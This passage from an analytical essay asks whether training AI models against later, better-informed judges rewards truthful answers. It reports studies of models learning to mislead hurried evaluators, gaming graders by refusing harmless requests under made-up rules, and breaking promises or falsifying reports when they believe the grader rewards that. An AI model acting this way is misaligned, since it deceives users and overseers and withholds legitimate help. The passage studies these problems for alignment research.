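A developer might try to avoid persistent errors by training only on questions that the later judge is almost sure to get right. If the judge gets them all right, the truthful and later-judge policies give the same answers and both score 100%. The developer then uses the model on other questions, including some that no judge will ever be able to answer. The minister might ask, for example, whether the wage rise discouraged small firms from opening in areas where nobody collected records.

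Suppose the developer asks 1,000 such questions, and a panel would be wrong about 400 of them. A truthful model that knows the answers gets all 1,000 right, while a model that says what the panel would say gets 600 right. The two models had identical training scores, and consulting the panel won't reveal the 400 false answers, because the panel would agree with them. In *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano expects this kind of failure wherever people cannot distinguish a good answerer from a bad one. If models acquire some knowledge faster than scientists do, such questions will become more common as models improve.

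A developer also has the most to gain from a truthful model on these questions, because no judge will ever find the answers and the model's answer may be the only good evidence anyone has. A model that follows the later-judge policy gives the panel's opinion instead. On questions that a judge will eventually answer, a truthful model mainly saves time.

Pairs of questions can sometimes distinguish a truthful model from one that models the judge, even when nobody knows the right answers. Suppose two regions had similar labour markets and the same wage rise, but one has complete payroll records and the other has only the flawed survey. If the model knows both regions well, its answers should be much the same for both if it is truthful. If it reports job losses only in the region where the panel would find them, it is probably modelling the panel.

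Christiano and colleagues consider a similar test for the vault, which compares two nearly identical situations where a person could detect the tampering in only one. A reporter that mentions tampering only in that situation is suspicious. They also give a counterexample, in which a dishonest reporter learns to keep its answers consistent under every comparison a person can make. This may take more computation than answering honestly, but they could not show that it always would. In the wage example, such a model could predict the panel's likely verdict on the well-documented region and give the same answer for the other region. To catch it, the developer would have to find a comparison on which its answers are inconsistent.

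## When the model can influence the judge

So far the model could predict the panel but not affect it. In practice, the panel may read the model's stored answer before it rules, just as Gooen's judge starts by reading everything the predictors have written. An AI judge may also have learned from text that the model produced. The probability q that the panel will rule the claim true then depends on the model's report r. The expected loss is still (r − q)² + q(1 − q), but the model can now reduce the second term, which was fixed before, by making the verdict more certain, whether or not the wage rise reduced youth employment.

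### A market that settles itself

Srinivasan and colleagues study judges who see the answers they score. In their self-resolving market, forecasters arrive one at a time. Each has some private evidence, sees all the earlier reports and gives one probability that a claim is true. After each report, the market has a small fixed chance of closing. When it closes, the last report becomes the verdict V. The last k forecasters get a flat fee, and the market scores everyone else against V. Nobody has to find out whether the claim is true. V stands in for the truth because the last forecaster has seen every earlier report and so has the most information.

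A report r earns the score V ln r + (1 − V) ln(1 − r), which is the negative of the cross-entropy. For any fixed verdict V, the score is highest when r equals V. The market then subtracts the score of the previous report, so a forecaster who repeats that report earns nothing.

Suppose the organiser wants to score about 100 forecasters and sets k at 25. The market should then close with probability 1/125 after each report. Each forecaster has about an 18% chance of being among the last 25 and receiving only the flat fee. Nobody knows which report will be last, so even the person who gives it has a reason to answer carefully. An organiser who has k trusted people can instead have them report last.

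### Misleading the judge and hedging

Let p be a forecaster's honest probability, and let b be the probability the judge would give the claim before considering any evidence of the judge's own. If the judge sees the forecaster's report and believes it, b equals the report r. If the judge doesn't see it, b is whatever the evidence available to both of them supports. Lemma 1 of Srinivasan and colleagues then says, in a slightly rearranged form, that

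expected V = p + w(b − p).

The forecaster should expect the verdict to equal their own belief plus an adjustment towards b. The weight w depends on what the judge may find out independently:

w = Σ P(s given T = 1) × P(s given T = 0) / [b × P(s given T = 1) + (1 − b) × P(s given T = 0)],

where the sum covers every piece of evidence s that the judge might find. If the judge learns nothing more, w is 1 and the verdict is simply b. If the judge's evidence settles the question, w is 0 and the forecaster has no influence.

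If the judge believes an honest report, b equals p and the adjustment disappears. This is the iterated-expectations result, which Srinivasan and colleagues call the martingale property. It doesn't guarantee that an honest report scores best, because the forecaster could also persuade the judge of a different one.

In their example, the market starts at 0.5, and the first forecaster's evidence can lead only to 0.49 or 0.99. The judge's own evidence changes the odds by just 1%. A forecaster who believes 0.49 and says so scores about −0.69. The same forecaster can claim 0.99 instead, which persuades the judge to say about 0.99 and raises the score to about −0.06. The false claim scores higher because cross-entropy rewards agreement near certainty more than exact agreement near one half.

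The same thing happens in the earlier example, where the model's evidence raised its probability from 0.5 to 0.7 and the judge could run tests that are right 90% of the time. The table assumes the judge believes whatever the model reports. It leaves out the subtraction for the previous report, which is the same for every answer when the market starts at 0.5.

| Independent tests the judge runs | Expected verdict if the model reports 0.99 | Score for reporting 0.99 | Score for honestly reporting 0.70 |
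|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | −0.06 | −0.61 |
| 1 | 0.97 | −0.14 | −0.61 |
| 2 | 0.89 | −0.54 | −0.61 |
| 3 | 0.80 | −0.93 | −0.61 |

With three tests, the lie costs more than it gains, because the judge will quite often find strong evidence against the claim and end up far from 0.99. In general, reporting r instead of p changes the expected score by

w(r − p) × ln(r/(1 − r)) − K,

where K is the ordinary penalty for misstating a probability, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a report of 0.99 and one test, the benefit is about 1.25 and the penalty about 0.78.

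Smaller exaggerations are harder to eliminate. Even with three tests, a report of 0.72 scores about 0.001 more than one of 0.70. The penalty K is close to zero for tiny exaggerations, while the benefit is proportional to the exaggeration. A model whose confidence starts above one half therefore gains by overstating it at least slightly, unless the judge's own evidence is conclusive.

Hiding the report from the judge would stop the model from misleading the judge. But b would then be 0.5, and the model would do best to shift its report towards 0.5, to 0.63, as it did for the judge who lacked its evidence. Srinivasan and colleagues consider running two separate markets on the same question and scoring each against the other, which has the same effect. They prefer a single market because two markets would each collect only half the information.

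### How much the judge has to learn independently

The cure for both misleading and hedging is a judge with plenty of evidence that the model lacks. Theorem 1 says how much is enough. If the judge has k such signals, and all signals are independent of one another once the truth is fixed, the size of the adjustment is at most

¼ × ((1 − e)/e − e/(1 − e)) × (1 − d)^k.

Here e is the smallest probability of any signal result, which limits how far a single piece of evidence can move anyone's opinion. d measures how informative the signals are, and equals 1 minus the largest overlap of any signal. A signal's overlap is the sum of √(p × q) over its possible results, where p is the result's probability if the claim is true and q is its probability if the claim is false. If the only signal is a test that is right 80% of the time, the overlap is 2 × √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.8, so d = 0.2.

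With e = 0.1 and d = 0.2, the bound is 2.22 × 0.8^k, which falls below 0.01 at 25 signals. The quality of the signals affects the number needed much more than e does. With tests that are right only 60% of the time, the judge would need 265. Reducing e from 0.1 to 0.001, which allows the model to hold much stronger private evidence, raises the number only from 25 to 46. The bound is also conservative, since it requires 11 tests that are right 90% of the time, while five are enough in the example above to bring the hedging adjustment below 0.01.

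For the minimum-wage question, 25 signals might mean 25 studies that each have a four-in-five chance of pointing the right way and make unrelated errors. Economists will probably publish more studies than that by 2037, but many will use the same data.

Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that, with enough signals, honesty is strictly better than any lie. This stronger result requires each forecaster's possible evidence to come from a finite list, so that only certain reports are believable. If no item on the list leads to 0.72, the judge has no reason to believe that report. The closer together the believable reports are, the more signals the judge needs. Nobody could write such a list for an AI model that has read most of the economics literature, so a developer can hope to make the gain from exaggeration small but not to remove it.

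### When everyone reports the same number

Even under ideal conditions, the theorem shows only that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no forecaster gains by lying if all the others are honest and believe the earlier reports. There are other equilibria. Suppose each forecaster expects everyone later to report 0.9 whatever their evidence. The verdict will then be 0.9, so the best report is also 0.9. The reports would contain no information about the claim, but no forecaster could do better by changing only their own report.

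The market makes this unattractive by rewarding only improvement on the previous report. If everyone reports 0.9, everyone after the first scored forecaster earns zero, less than they would expect to earn if all were honest. A developer who rewards a model only for agreeing with a later one loses this protection, because the first model gets the best possible score on every question if both always say 1.

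Everyone could also swap the meanings of "true" and "false", though forecasters are unlikely to coordinate on that by accident. They could do more damage if the market scored each report against the report made a fixed, even number of steps later. Forecasters could then alternate between 0 and 1, always matching their judge and completely contradicting the previous forecaster, for an unlimited reward. Using the same final judge for everyone prevents this.

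Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which online workers found such an equilibrium. They repeatedly played a simple game that paid them according to how their reports compared with other players'. They soon coordinated on untruthful reports that earned more, while a group that received fixed pay was more truthful. Lehmann notes that the game was unusually easy to exploit and that telling the truth in it took no effort.

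A trial by Karger and colleagues in 2021, which Lehmann also reviews, had a better result. It randomly assigned 1,284 people to different incentives for ten forecasting tasks. Some learned that they would earn most by predicting the answers of "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts. This group was more accurate than people with no incentive, and not significantly less accurate than people scored against real outcomes. The superforecasters were a separate group, and they had a reason to be accurate because their own scores depended on real outcomes. In a chain of models that judge one another, no model's score would depend on real outcomes.

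### Where the assumptions fail

The theorems assume that everyone starts from the same prior, reasons perfectly, and knows that everyone else does too. They also assume that the final report is honest. Economists do not all share a prior, so the adjustment may remain no matter how many studies the panel reads.

Perfect reasoning is an especially strong requirement for a judge who reads the model's answer. Real panels would probably treat a report of 0.7 as a vague sign of confidence, rather than work out how strong the evidence behind it must be, and pay more attention to the accompanying argument. Lemma 1 doesn't cover arguments. A model that writes well could persuade the panel without any evidence, and training can make answers more persuasive without making them more accurate.

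Independence can also fail because of the model's own answer. Suppose the minister publishes the model's honest report of 0.7 in 2027, and several economists rely on it in their papers. A panel that treats those papers as fresh evidence counts the model's evidence twice. Its odds rise from 7:3 to 49:9, so b is about 0.84 instead of 0.7. If the panel then runs one test that is right 90% of the time, the expected verdict is about 0.78. So 0.7 is no longer the best report, even though it was honest and the panel believed it. A model that learned this from training would have a reason to report higher probabilities when it predicts that other people will repeat its answer.

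Paying the last judge a flat fee removes one reason to lie, but it does not guarantee honesty. Economists on a panel may still want to protect their reputations or earlier papers. An AI judge may have learned in training to predict what an even later judge would say, in which case its report is not an honest opinion either.

Current AI systems don't behave much like the theorem's ideal forecasters. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) had AI agents trade in experimental prediction markets and make public announcements. In 99% of the markets, the agents on average hoarded information. Their announcements were much shorter than their private reasoning and differed from it in content. Telling the agents about earlier results increased outright deception. In two rounds they briefly became more honest, as if the game were about to end, and then went back to deceiving. The study concludes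 that they could not plan ahead, so they might miss both the honest equilibrium and the most profitable lie.

### A successor as the judge

A developer might use a later model from the same company as the judge instead of a panel. The two models would share much of their training data, so their priors may well be closer than those of two economists. The later model might also have the evidence behind the earlier model's answer, which would give the earlier model less reason to hedge. But Theorem 1 requires evidence that the earlier model lacked, and a later model that learned economics from the same papers may repeat the same mistakes.

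This can make deferred evaluation fail even if the model is honest. If both models rely on the flawed survey, the earlier one sincerely gives a wrong answer, its successor approves it, and training reinforces the mistake. If the earlier model has noticed the flaw but expects its successor to miss it, it has an incentive to give the wrong answer that its successor would approve.

Language models' errors overlap a great deal. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. When one model's answers were used to mark the others, weaker models scored too high because the mistakes they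 shared with the marking model were counted as correct. Stronger models scored too low because some of their correct answers were to questions the marking model got wrong. A successor that is better overall would mostly overrate its predecessor, but it could still underrate it on topics where the successor has become worse.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that errors overlapped more among recent models. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly in roughly 92% of a set of comparisons between two answers, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. At that correlation, when one such judge is wrong, another is also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors were independent. If a model's errors and its successor's were this correlated, the successor would approve more than half of the model's mistakes.

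More judges of the same kind would add little. Hossain and colleagues estimate that n correlated judges are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the average correlation. The three frontier models are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. At ρ = 0.56, even an unlimited number would be equivalent to fewer than 1.8. This estimate describes how precisely the judges' votes measure an average, so it isn't the k in Theorem 1, but it suggests that 25 independent signals would be hard to obtain from AI judges alone. The errors of weaker, openly available models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the frontier models. Adding five of these weaker models to six frontier judges doubled the estimate from 1.9 to 3.8.

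Shared errors can also lean in the same direction, which makes them easier to predict. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine AI judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. In about half of these shared errors, the judges reported a contradiction where there was none.

A successor may correct many of its predecessor's errors. *ProbeLLM* (2026) describes an automated search for questions that models get wrong. It reports that the error rate on such questions fell from 75% for GPT-3.5 to 29% for GPT-5.2, and that the number of distinct groups of failures fell from 16 to 5, though some weaknesses persisted across versions. Upgrading a judge does not always help as much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of AI judge made correlated errors, and that the correlation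 remained when higher-tier models from the same vendors did the judging.

Judges also tend to favour answers from models like themselves. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) asked nine AI judges to mark answers to difficult questions without a reference solution. One judge from the Qwen family marked a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and the Qwen model scored 41%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after Goel and colleagues allowed for accuracy. They note that this correlation does not prove that similarity causes the higher marks.

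In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) separated this preference from answer quality by comparing how different judges treated the same model family. On average, a judge from that family gave it 6.7 percentage points more support than judges from other families did. Much of the difference was associated with how predictable the text was to the judge, but some remained after the researchers accounted for predictability. *Play Favorites* (2025) found the preference in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral ones.

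Training one model on another's text can create a similar bias. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained small "student" models on answers written by larger models, then used the larger models as judges. Their bias score measures how far a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of two judges' win rates for that student. For one pair of judges, the score was 23.6% when the judge itself had written the training answers, about 20% when a model descended from the judge had written them, and 2.8% when the writer came from a different series in the judge's family. The judges could not reliably recognise their students' answers, so the bias did not depend on knowing whose answers they were judging. The bias was weakest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and stronger on subjective ones.

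In those experiments the student learned from the judge, but a successor may learn from the model it judges. The bias could plausibly arise in that case too, because the two models would still end up with similar styles. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, the bias score for GPT and Gemini judges fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. A probability alone has no style, so this bias matters mainly when the successor also reads the model's reasoning.

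The earlier model's text can also pass on its factual mistakes. *When Generated Information Returns* (2026) examines models that write new articles after reading earlier generated ones. Whether an error survived depended on both the fact and the model. A false location for one event, for example, often survived as one of several competing accounts. A wrong claim about minimum wages in the model's 2027 answer could likewise reach a successor in 2037 as one side of an apparent dispute among sources, even though every source on that side had copied that answer.

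## What experiments show about models and better-informed judges

No published experiment seems to have trained a model on verdicts that a judge actually reached months or years after the answers were given. Researchers have trained forecasting models on questions that events later settled, but they graded those models on outcomes rather than a judge's opinion. The evidence on deferred evaluation therefore comes from studies that reproduce only part of the process.

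The most direct studies either train a model to please a weak or hurried judge and then show its answers to a stronger or better-informed one, or change what a model believes about its grader and test whether its behaviour changes. Studies of people's slower judgements, of forecasters who predict each other, and of how well AI judges evaluate newer models are only analogous, because they show how judges and forecasts behave but not what a language model learns when its reward depends on them.

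### Forecasting a slower judgement

In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018), Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues wanted algorithms that could predict what a person would conclude after careful thought. They hoped to train mostly on quick judgements, because careful ones are expensive to collect. They gathered about 25,000 judgements from more than 800 people on two tasks. In one, people compared rough quantities without looking anything up, for example whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. In the other, they judged whether statements by American politicians were true, and could search the web. On the quantity questions, each person gave a probability within 15 seconds, then could revise it during the next 60 seconds and again during another 180. The limits for the political statements were 30, 90 and 360 seconds.

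Slow judgements were more accurate than fast ones, but by less than the researchers had hoped, and they concluded that the dataset was unlikely to be a good testing ground. They also could not separate differences in people's skill from noise. Each task had fewer than 2,500 questions, which was too few for the algorithms to learn which ones people find hard.

One comparison is still useful because it includes a predictor that knew every right answer. The table shows the mean squared error between each method's predictions and people's slow judgements, so lower is better.

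| Method of predicting slow judgements | Political statements | Quantities |
|---|---|---|
| State the right answer with full confidence | 0.242 | 0.216 |
| Always say 50% | 0.137 | 0.138 |
| Regression on people's answers to the same question | 0.123 | 0.098 |
| Know the right answer, then give people's average probability for true or false statements | 0.112 | 0.111 |

A predictor that knew the truth and stated it plainly did worse than one that always said 50%. People's answers were often far from 50%, but the figures imply that on average they gave the right answer a probability of only about 65%. So some answers must have been confident and wrong, and others unsure. Knowing the truth helped once the predictor allowed for both. The comparison distinguishes the truthful policy from the later-judge policy, at least when judges are this fallible. It does not test the present-judge policy,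 because none of the methods simply repeated a person's fast answer.

The regression needed very few slow judgements. When Evans and colleagues kept only about 3% of them in the training data, its error rose from 0.123 to 0.127 on the political statements and from 0.098 to 0.114 on the quantities. But the fast and slow judgements hardly differed, which made the slow ones easy to predict. A developer with only a few late verdicts may not do as well if they differ more from the early ones.

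The right answers about politics came from professional fact-checkers. In a footnote, the researchers call this supposed truth "just an especially slow judgment of an expert" and say an algorithm could model it that way. The predictor that "knew the truth" about politics therefore had the fact-checkers' conclusions. Training an algorithm to predict those conclusions from the volunteers' quick guesses would have been a small version of deferred evaluation, but the researchers did not try it.

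Forecasting a judge works much better when the judge is good. In the trial of 1,284 people described earlier, from *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021), participants forecast COVID-19 cases, the weather, share prices and oil prices about four weeks ahead. On a standardised scale where lower is better, the median error was −0.52 for people scored against the superforecasters and −0.53 for people scored against the actual outcomes. It was −0.34 for people with no incentive to be accurate and −0.87 for the superforecasters themselves.

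The group scored against the panel did slightly worse on a second measure (−0.51 against −0.61), a statistically significant difference. This measure adds up the squared distances between the outcome and each of five points in a person's stated range, so it penalises anyone who honestly gives a wide range. The difference may partly reflect how wide people's ranges were.

The trial cannot distinguish the truthful policy from the later-judge policy, because the two should differ little when the panel is well calibrated. It also cannot distinguish either of them from the present-judge policy, because the panel made only one set of forecasts and never revised it.

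Karger and colleagues then used the method on questions much more like the one about the minimum wage. Two teams of about a dozen forecasters with strong records estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under eleven policies and two combinations of policies, and each person tried to match the other team's median. The teams converged on recommendations that the researchers think stand up well in hindsight. But nobody could observe the deaths under policies that governments never adopted, so the agreement does not show that the estimates were right.

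The method's main weakness, which the researchers acknowledge, is that a forecaster who has found an important article in an obscure language does best to ignore it if the other team is unlikely to know of it. They recommend large teams. If each of 50 opponents has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is only about 0.5%. The flaw in the economists' survey is harder to catch this way, because people who learned the same methods from the same teachers tend to miss the same things.

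### Training on quick approval

When a language model learns from hurried judges, it can get better at convincing them without getting better at the task. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed this with small models and human evaluators. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a reward model to imitate people's ratings and then trains the language model to score well on it. The researchers used RLHF on questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens and on programming exercises. They then gave people three minutes to judge each answer about a passage and ten minutes to judge each program.

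| Task and source of the training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general preferences of chatbot users | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Passages, people's ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

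Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. The trained model learned to invent or select evidence, to keep its arguments consistent, and to avoid the obvious mistakes that had helped evaluators spot wrong answers before. Its programs became harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test that evaluators wrote, though the model had never seen those tests in training. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so they had not become careless.

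Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness. These models improved at the task and misled people far less often when they were wrong, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning in general. For the passages, "correct" meant the answer chosen by three to five readers who had no time limit. The experiment can therefore distinguish the present-judge policy, which pleases people in a hurry, from the other two, but on the passages it cannot distinguish a truthful model from one that predicts patient readers. The programs allow a cleaner comparison with the truth because each had to pass an average of 34 tests.

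The researchers tried to detect misleading answers by examining their models' internals. They adapted a detector that had identified deliberately planted bad behaviour almost perfectly in another model, but it did little better than guessing on theirs.

### Feedback after the consequences

Telling the evaluator what happened next can remove much of the incentive to please people in the moment. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise shoppers who could not see all the products' features. A larger language model played the customer, chose a product and compared the service of two chatbots. In ordinary training it compared them right after the conversation, while in hindsight training it first learned a simulated result of the purchase, such as whether the television had the resolution the customer wanted.

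When chatbots were trained on immediate feedback, customers' satisfaction rose, but the real value they received fell below zero, so they would have done better to buy nothing. One chatbot told a customer who required 8K resolution that two televisions had it, when neither did. A chatbot trained with hindsight said that none of the available televisions had it. Among chatbots trained this way, value to customers rose along with satisfaction.

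The researchers checked the result with 200 people, who each used one of the two kinds of chatbot and rated it twice on a five-point scale. Before people learned how their purchases had turned out, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback averaged 3.74 and the one trained on hindsight feedback averaged 3.69. After buyers learned whether the product met their needs, the first chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. The regret rate was 64% with the first and 23% with the second. Real value, scored as −1 for an unsuitable purchase and 1 for the cheapest suitable one, averaged −0.16 with the first and 0.43 with the second.

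This is good evidence that a better-informed judge can reward truthful answers more than answers that merely sound good today. The result distinguishes the truthful policy from the present-judge policy but not from the later-judge policy, because a customer who knows the television's resolution will usually reward an honest answer about it. The delay was also simulated, and a buyer soon notices a missing feature, whereas no one will ever be able to directly observe which jobs a minimum wage had destroyed by 2032.

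Even the shopping judge lacked some information. In the trial with people, buyers found out whether a product met their main requirement, but those who bought nothing learned nothing new, so a chatbot that talked someone out of a suitable purchase could keep its good rating. If buyers never learned about a cheaper suitable product, they would also have no reason to lower the rating of a chatbot that failed to mention it. A model trained on such ratings could learn to exploit these persistent errors.

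Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight helps even if the simulated consequences come from the chatbot's own model of the world. The chatbot's advice does not alter the simulation, so it gains nothing by raising false hopes about a purchase. This addresses the chatbot's influence over the judge, but not errors in the simulation that the chatbot can predict. If the simulation wrongly treats every expensive television as reliable, the best-scoring chatbot will recommend expensive televisions.

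### When the stronger judge is fooled too

A judge can also know more because it is a more capable model. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used two levels of judge in an experiment at Meta and Yale. They treated OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as the "gold standard" and had it score other models' answers from 0 to 9. They then trained a set of much smaller judges on those scores and used the small judges to reward three language models during training. The gold-standard judge scored the three models' answers to 1,000 new requests, but these scores did not affect the rewards.

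Some of the small judges gave a score immediately. Models trained with them eventually earned close to the maximum of 9 from their own judge, but their scores from the gold-standard judge rose for a time and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. Other small judges had learned from the gold-standard judge's written reasoning, and they reasoned in writing before scoring. Models trained with these judges kept improving in the scores they got from both their own judge and the gold-standard judge. Their gold-standard scores rose fastest after about 700 to 1,000 training steps.

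The model trained from Llama-3.1-8B with reasoning judges got high scores from the gold-standard judge by refusing harmless requests, making up a rule that forbade them, and adding text that praised the refusal. All 100 outputs that the researchers inspected followed this pattern. The scores alone would have suggested that the reasoning judges had taught the models to write better answers. The gold-standard judge still gave high marks after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn it about the trick.

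The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge from outside the experiment. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the small model's answers to those of a Gemini baseline 89.6% of the time. The small model therefore ranked above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%), but it scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. A version trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers used similar tricks and scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, almost level with o3 on both.

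With the judges that scored immediately, the stronger judge rejected answers that the weaker one had rewarded, so the experiment exposes the present-judge policy. It does not expose that policy with the reasoning judges, because the weaker and stronger judges made the same mistake. A model that had learned only to score well with the weaker judge also scored well with the stronger one. This is the persistent error from the three-policy comparison. Neither judge's scores distinguished this model from a good one, so the researchers had to read the answers.

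Ordinary tests of the judges did not predict these results. A 14-billion-parameter judge that scored immediately got 87.8 out of 100 for agreement with the gold standard, slightly above the 85.9 of a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. Yet only the reasoning judge produced models that the gold standard rated highly. Reasoning judges trained without the gold standard's written reasoning failed in the same way as the immediate ones, and Liu and colleagues conclude that access to that reasoning was essential. A plausible explanation is that a judge that learns to copy the gold standard's reasoning also learns its weaknesses, so both overrate the same answers.

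In *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained AI judges to pick the correct answer from two attempts at an olympiad-style mathematics problem. One set of answers came from older or smaller models, which solved about a quarter of the problems at the first attempt, and the other from newer or larger models, which solved about 45%. In all nine combinations of three base models and three training methods, judges trained on the weaker models' answers were less accurate on the stronger models' answers, by between 0.9 and 6.2 percentage points. Training on the stronger models' answers instead improved accuracy on them by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

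Under deferred evaluation, a newer judge marks older answers. Singh and colleagues tested this direction too and describe the results as fairly good, but training a judge on newer answers did not reliably make it better at marking older ones. Compared with judges trained on the older answers, judges trained on the newer ones were less accurate in six of the nine combinations, by up to 3.3 points, and more accurate in three, by up to 2.1. A judge in 2037 would also start from a far more capable base model, which might matter much more. The study shows only that a judge's error rate depends on whose answers it is marking. No one trained a model against these judges, so the results cannot be used to distinguish the three policies.

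### Whether models act on beliefs about the grader

None of these experiments shows whether a model has learned something about its judge or has only picked up habits that happen to score well. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested this more directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) by changing what models believed about the grader. They did this because a model serving its grader behaves just like one doing what its developer intends whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

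The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers. One copy was taught that OpenAI's automatic grader rewards finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders insist on honesty. The other was taught the reverse. The researchers used training rather than the prompt to convey these claims because a capable model might recognise a test and choose whatever it thought the testers wanted. They then gave both copies a programming task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the job only by breaking that promise.

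They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned the grader wanted the task finished, and 9% of the time if it had learned the grader wanted honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying reports, showed the same contrast between the early and late versions.

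The method gave similar results for choices with no moral weight, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in computer code. Averaged over 14 tests, the models increasingly followed the grader over users, developers and an invented European law as training went on. Their preferences changed much less when the documents set two of those other authorities against each other. Training for capabilities therefore seems to have increased the weight the models gave to the grader's wishes in particular, rather than to authority in general.

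Højmark and colleagues also examined models that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. In one such version of gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose less, from 2 to 15 points.

The rise during o3's training was clear on only two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the others. When the researchers first checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular authority, it failed to identify the one trained to please users on three of four tests, perhaps because that training had not fully worked. Later versions of o3 might also have shown the rise because they absorbed the documents better, but the researchers examined this and several other explanations and found that none accounted for the results.

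The promise-breaking experiment distinguishes a model that serves its present judge from one that does what its developer intends. This is close to distinguishing the present-judge policy from the truthful one, but not quite the same, because the model chose how to act and did not state what it believed about the world. The experiment does not test for the later-judge policy, because the grader in the documents scores answers immediately.

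Models sometimes write down their reasoning about graders. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task's story. OpenAI's published version of their post reports that such reasoning increased during capabilities training for o3 and newer models, in tests of alignment, tests of ability, and games. In tests designed to bring the behaviour out, Højmark and colleagues found that two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so at least some of those actions came with no written mention of the grader.

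Newer models provide similar evidence. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's findings that early versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted their work accordingly. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader, even though neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward.

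*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that awareness of being tested rose from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Reducing that awareness made models do more covert harm, and increasing it made them do less. Some of their good behaviour therefore depended on believing they were being tested.

Reasoning about a grader does not prove that a model will cheat. The LessWrong essay *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* questions whether some of the published transcripts show metagaming at all. It quotes Schoen and Nitishinskaya's statements that successful cheating stayed very rare during the training they studied and that metagaming is not harmful in itself. The belief-changing experiment is stronger evidence than the transcripts because it measures what the model does when the grader's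 wishes change.

The same method could test for the later-judge policy. A developer would use invented documents to tell two copies of a model that the economists' survey is flawed. One copy would also learn that the panel of 2037 still trusts the survey, and the other that the panel has stopped using it. With the numbers from the original example, the first copy of a later-judge model should put the chance that the wage rise reduced youth employment at about 0.64, and the second at about 0.14. Both copies of a truthful model should answer 0.1. Both copies of a present-judge model should also give the same answer as each other, the one today's economists would give.

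A model may reasonably treat the panel's opinion as evidence. If it learns that experts in 2037 still use the survey, it may begin to doubt that the survey is flawed, and this honest change of mind would look like an attempt to please the panel. Højmark and colleagues had a similar problem when they described only one authority's preferences, because models inferred that the other authorities wanted the same thing. They solved it by stating two opposing preferences in the same set of documents. For the survey, the documents would have to establish the flaw so firmly that the panel's continued trust in the survey could only be a mistake.

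## Changes to the scheme that could favour truthful answers

If such a test showed that a model was forecasting the panel, the developer could try changing the reward. Forecasting earns more reward than truthful answering because the panel makes errors that last until 2037, the model can predict those errors, and the model has evidence that the panel lacks. Most proposed changes weaken one of these causes. A model that forecasts the verdict can adapt to nearly all of the changes, so their value depends on how much more reward it still earns than a truthful model.

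### Changes to the verdict

Asking the panel for a probability removes the distortion caused by forcing it to rule yes or no, but it does not correct the panel's errors.

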